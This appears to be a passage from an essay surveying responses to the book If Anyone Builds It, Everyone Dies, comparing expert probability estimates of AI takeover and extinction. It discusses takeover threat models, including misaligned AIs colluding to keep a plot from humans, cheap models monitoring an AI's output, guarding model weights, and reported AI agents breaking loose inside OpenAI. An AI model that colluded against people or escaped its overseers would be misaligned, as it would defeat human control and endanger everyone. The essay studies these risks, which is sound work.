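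Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes account of the earlier stages, but people find that hard to do. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should go up. Similarly, if ordinary training fails to align an AI, alignment is probably harder than we thought, and better methods are less likely to work too.

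Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 95 percent chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 45 percent chance. Before anyone tries either, each has a 70 percent chance, as in Adelstein's table. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is very likely hard, and the chance that better methods will work drops to about 49 percent. Using that figure in the table raises the total from 2.6 to about 4.4 percent.

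Adelstein says his figures already allow for the earlier failures, and they may. Even if they don't, the fallacy can't explain most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Given his figures for the first two rows, the total couldn't exceed 27 percent even if everything further down were certain to fail, so Yudkowsky has to show that Adelstein is wrong about ordinary training.

Soares, by contrast, argued in a 2022 essay that ruin is "disjunctive", meaning that many separate routes lead to it. For things to go well, he thought, somebody must know how to align the AI, an organization must have enough time to do it properly, and the people in charge must then use the result well. If survival requires five such things and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is about a third. These are the same numbers as in Adelstein's example, with survival and extinction swapped.

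So it matters which of them described the problem correctly. Multiplying the chances of failure makes sense if any one of the safeguards would be enough to save us, but if we need all of them, we should multiply the chances of success. Several of Adelstein's safeguards also have requirements of their own. Better alignment methods, for example, will save us only if somebody finds them in time, can tell that they work and persuades the leading companies to use them. For a 70 percent chance that all three happen, each needs a chance of about 89 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the safeguard has only about a 50 percent chance of working.

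But Soares's requirements can also be met in more than one way. An organization might get the time it needs from a lead over its rivals, a treaty or an unexpected slowdown in progress. If each of these had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 88 percent. Neither man can establish near-certainty or safety from the structure of the list alone. With five requirements, ruin reaches 95 percent only if each has no more than about a 55 percent chance of being met, so the argument depends on whether the evidence supports figures that low.

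*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Soares's form of the argument to support a weaker conclusion. It argues that racing to build superintelligence goes well only if a whole series of assumptions is true, and that it's hard to be more than 90 percent confident that they all are, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill answered, correctly, that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin and that his review hadn't attacked that claim. The reply gives a good reason to fear a race, but it doesn't defend near-certainty.

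### Questions that were still open

MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is "high, but not extremely high", giving 1 to 40 percent as an example. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says the book disappointed him mainly because he had seen it as Yudkowsky and Soares's chance to present their strongest arguments. He wants people to do many things that each help a little, including some that would slow AI down. When the reply accused him of staking everything on one plan, he said this described Yudkowsky and Soares better.

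Adelstein and Kraus both think the book relies too heavily on its comparison with human evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and add clever tests. Adelstein adds that evolution favored creatures that had many descendants, whether or not they cared about descendants, whereas developers can try to train an AI to care about the intended aim.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement much as Soares answered Greenberg. An AI trained to paint a barn red might end up liking red barns, bright colors or approving looks. An engineer could try to tell these drives apart by offering the AI a blue barn or leaving it unsupervised. Evolution couldn't run such tests, so *m*, the probability of misalignment, should be somewhat lower than the comparison with evolution suggests. It is hard to say how much lower, because an engineer can test only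 for drives somebody has thought of.

The supplement also concedes that some comparisons make alignment look easier, then points out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, don't copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humans. Kraus objects that this is just another analogy. One could answer that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants.

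Kraus thinks the best reason for hope is that AIs could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds this too bold, because he thinks it's hard to rule out AIs that are clever enough to have useful ideas and well enough aligned not to murder anyone.

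Such help might need a way to check the AI's work, as mathematics has. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so people can rely on it without trusting the AI that helped write it. Nobody has a similar way to check an AI's aims, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this is a serious obstacle. But people might still recognize some good ideas without a perfect test, and even a few would lower *c*.

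Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. He sees many points in the story of Sable where more careful people could have stopped it. The company could have guarded Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and laboratories could have guarded their equipment. Cheap language models could have read everything Sable wrote and looked for signs of a plot. There may also be billions of other capable AIs by the time a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those AIs to side with one another against us, because we won't know how to align them either.

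Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent that. If a plot needed a hundred AIs to stay silent and each had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the plot would stay secret only about 13 percent of the time. But if the hundred were copies of one model, they would tend to make the same decision, and the chance that any of them reported the plot could be as low as 2 percent. So this hope depends partly on how different the AIs are.

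Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. He finds it implausible that the story's world has an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis but no real safety testing or meaningful regulation. Such an AI existed eleven months after his review, and people were more alert than in the story. Outside evaluators had worked inside Anthropic, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

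On the other hand, there was also some support for the supplement's warning that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Yudkowsky and Soares write in their anniversary essay that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and that the company only partly admitted it at the end of July. Kraus was right that people would notice more than the story allows, but it was less clear that they would act in time.

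He concludes that Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent was premature, and that it's also far too early for skeptics to declare victory. His questions about alignment and takeover correspond to *m* and *k*. Disagreement among experts on these questions doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who could still be right. But their book would have to settle both questions almost completely to make a reader nearly certain.

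### "Everyone (probably) dies"

In a very favorable review, Zvi Mowshowitz restates the thesis with its conditions about present circumstances and current techniques. He agrees with it, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". His version is almost the same as the mildest sentence in Yudkowsky's TIME article and the one on MIRI's home page in 2026, both of which call extinction the most likely result.

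Mowshowitz's "probably" is too vague to show how far he is from Yudkowsky and Soares. He agrees with them that building superintelligence under present conditions would be very unwise. He thinks a good counterargument would have to show that we are very likely to succeed, not just that extinction is uncertain. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, which is reasonable when deciding whether to risk everyone's life, but it doesn't help establish whether the risk is 60 percent or 98 percent.

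*The statement "IABIED" is true* (Kendiukhov, 2025), whose title uses the book's initials, offers a bolder defense. Kendiukhov finds the book's arguments valid, but says its central claim would be true even if more than 95 percent of them were wrong, because people have to solve many different, hard and independent problems quickly and at the same time.

Kendiukhov's argument works for some sets of problems. If twenty independent problems each had a 50 percent chance of killing us, survival would be almost impossible, and removing five would hardly help. But if 95 percent of them turned out to be imaginary, only one would remain, and the risk would be 50 percent. We could then be nearly certain of extinction only if we knew that the remaining problem was nearly always fatal. The book's conclusion also depends on some arguments that others can't replace. If Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong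 that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, it wouldn't matter how many of their arguments about training were right. Kendiukhov is correct that a true conclusion can survive bad arguments, but a reader who rejects 95 percent of the arguments has lost most of the reasons for being sure of it.

### Newspapers and magazines

Reviewers in the general press had less to say about probabilities. Stephen Marche was hostile in the New York Times. In *The end is nigh* (2025), published in the Spectator, Ball calls the book a mixture of third-rate science fiction, low-grade analysis of technology and bad geopolitics. He thinks it explains well how current models work but skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail, an objection the specialists shared. He also thinks the proposed military strikes could start a nuclear war. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) was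 more favorable. It notes that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe and that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but says a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right".

Adelstein raises the same problem, noting that many people have predicted human extinction and all of them have been wrong. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction, so we would see only failed ones however dangerous the world was. Yudkowsky's mistake about nanotechnology is better evidence, because it shows that he has been too sure of a particular disaster by a particular date. That is a good reason to discount his confidence somewhat, but it doesn't show whether his argument about AI contains the same kind of mistake.

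### The critics a year later

In the fall of 2026, several researchers who had never shared MIRI's near-certainty began to sound much more frightened. The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mainly because AI was helping with the work. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Even those of them who expected it soonest had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

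Shlegeris replied to that forecast on X, and Wennerberg (2026) quotes the reply in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Shlegeris saw a "very real possibility", maybe 20 percent, that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally. People might be dead or enslaved, or living with the consequences of bioweapons or a major war. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attributes the same words to Paul Christiano, apparently by mistake, since Wennerberg had quoted them as Shlegeris's five days earlier.

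Shlegeris's 20 percent covers a single year and includes outcomes other than extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Soares's "more than 50%" within ten years. Shlegeris didn't say that the risk would recur every year. If it did, humanity would have about an 11 percent chance of avoiding those outcomes for a decade, but a danger that comes from one sudden burst of progress may be much smaller once people have got through it.

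Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Soares gave more than 50 percent for the same outcome over the same period. Both figures are lower bounds, so the two men's actual estimates could be closer together or further apart. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, sets no time limit and puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, which is alarming but far from near-certainty.

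Christiano, by then a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture that month that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on an AI takeover. In 2023 he had guessed that the probability of a takeover by human-built AIs was about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it and about 15 percent all things considered, so his estimate for careless development had hardly changed. He now thought the danger could arrive very soon. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

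Mowshowitz's view hadn't changed much either. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he called it realistic "although unlikely" that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. He had seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built that year likely to go well, which fits the "probably" in his review. Eight days later, on Thanksgiving, he was thankful that we didn't "yet seem doomed".

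The psychologist Steven Pinker had expressed skepticism about AI catastrophes in a 2018 book, and he was still unconvinced that there was much to fear when he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* in Quillette on November 23 (Pinker, 2026). He mainly criticizes AI 2027, a scenario by Lifland's group in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He quotes the passage describing this under the heading "Really? Really?" Scott Alexander, who coauthored the scenario, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, and Pinker treats even that as far too high. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

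Pinker's mockery of the details does little to weaken MIRI's case, because MIRI already agrees that any particular story is unlikely to come true. But his essay shows that not everyone shared the new alarm. It was strongest among people who already took the danger seriously and now expected it sooner.

Expecting superintelligence sooner doesn't bring those people any closer to MIRI on the conditional claim. Suppose a critic puts *c* at 50 percent and a MIRI supporter puts it at 98. If both see a 30 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, their forecasts of extinction in that period are 15 and 29 percent. If news then persuades both to double the 30 percent, their forecasts rise to 30 and 59 percent. The critic's forecast is now about as high as the supporter's was before, but the gap between them has doubled. To close it, one of them would have to change their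 mind about what a superintelligence would do, and neither Christiano's coin-flip estimate nor Soares's recent interviews show much sign of that.

On policy, one critic did move closer to MIRI. In 2025, Shlegeris had thought fairly incremental measures were much more promising than a worldwide ban. Now Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, was asking AI companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He feared that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and that the companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. MIRI would want the pause to continue long after the secrets were safe.
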